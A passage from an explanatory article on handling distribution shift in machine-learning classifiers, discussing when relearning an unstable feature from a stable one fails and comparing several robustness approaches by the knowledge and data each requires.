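The method fails if the stable feature carries no information about the label, and it becomes impractical if the feature carries very little. If the core cue were right only 51% of the time, the cues would agree 49.2% of the time when q is 0.1 and 50.8% when q is 0.9. Telling those rates apart takes thousands of examples. The stable model's probabilities must also be accurate, because the correction depends on them.

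The other main requirement is that the features be independent given the label. Suppose that after the shift the auxiliary cue copies the core cue, including its mistakes. The two always agree, so the formula gives q = 1.5, which is impossible. Capping q at 1 would make the model treat a cue that is right 75% of the time as always right. Other violations give no obvious sign. Let S and U be independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1. The label could be 1 only when both are 1, or it could be 1 only when S is 1 and U is 0. The unlabelled data and the relation between S and the label are the same in both cases, but U has the opposite meaning. The method still reached 88.6% in a simulation that broke the independence condition, so the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

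### What each approach must know in advance

| Approach | Knowledge it depends on | Additional data |
|---|---|---|
| Aux-outputs and In-N-Out | The label and the auxiliary variable depend on the same features of the input | Unlabelled examples with the auxiliary variable, preferably including the new setting |
| Priming | Which part of the input usually matters | None |
| Medical-knowledge bottleneck | Which visible signs bear on the diagnosis | Scans with written reports |
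| Language-model coefficients | The direction and rough size of each effect | None |
| Relearning an unstable feature | Which feature is stable, and that its errors are independent of the unstable one's | Unlabelled examples from the new setting |

Developers who can collect unlabelled data where people will use the model have more options. A team mapping crops can download unlabelled satellite images of Kentucky, so In-N-Out suits its problem well. A company selling a diagnostic model to hospitals it has never worked with may at first have no such data and have to rely more on medical knowledge.

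Relearning is the only one of these approaches that uses the unstable feature after the shift, so it can help most when that feature is informative there. But it first needs a stable feature. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* used invariant risk minimisation to find one in its experiments, which requires training environments where the unstable feature's relationship to the label varies. If the supposedly stable feature has changed too, the provisional labels will contain errors that the correction does not account for, and unlabelled data alone may not reveal them.
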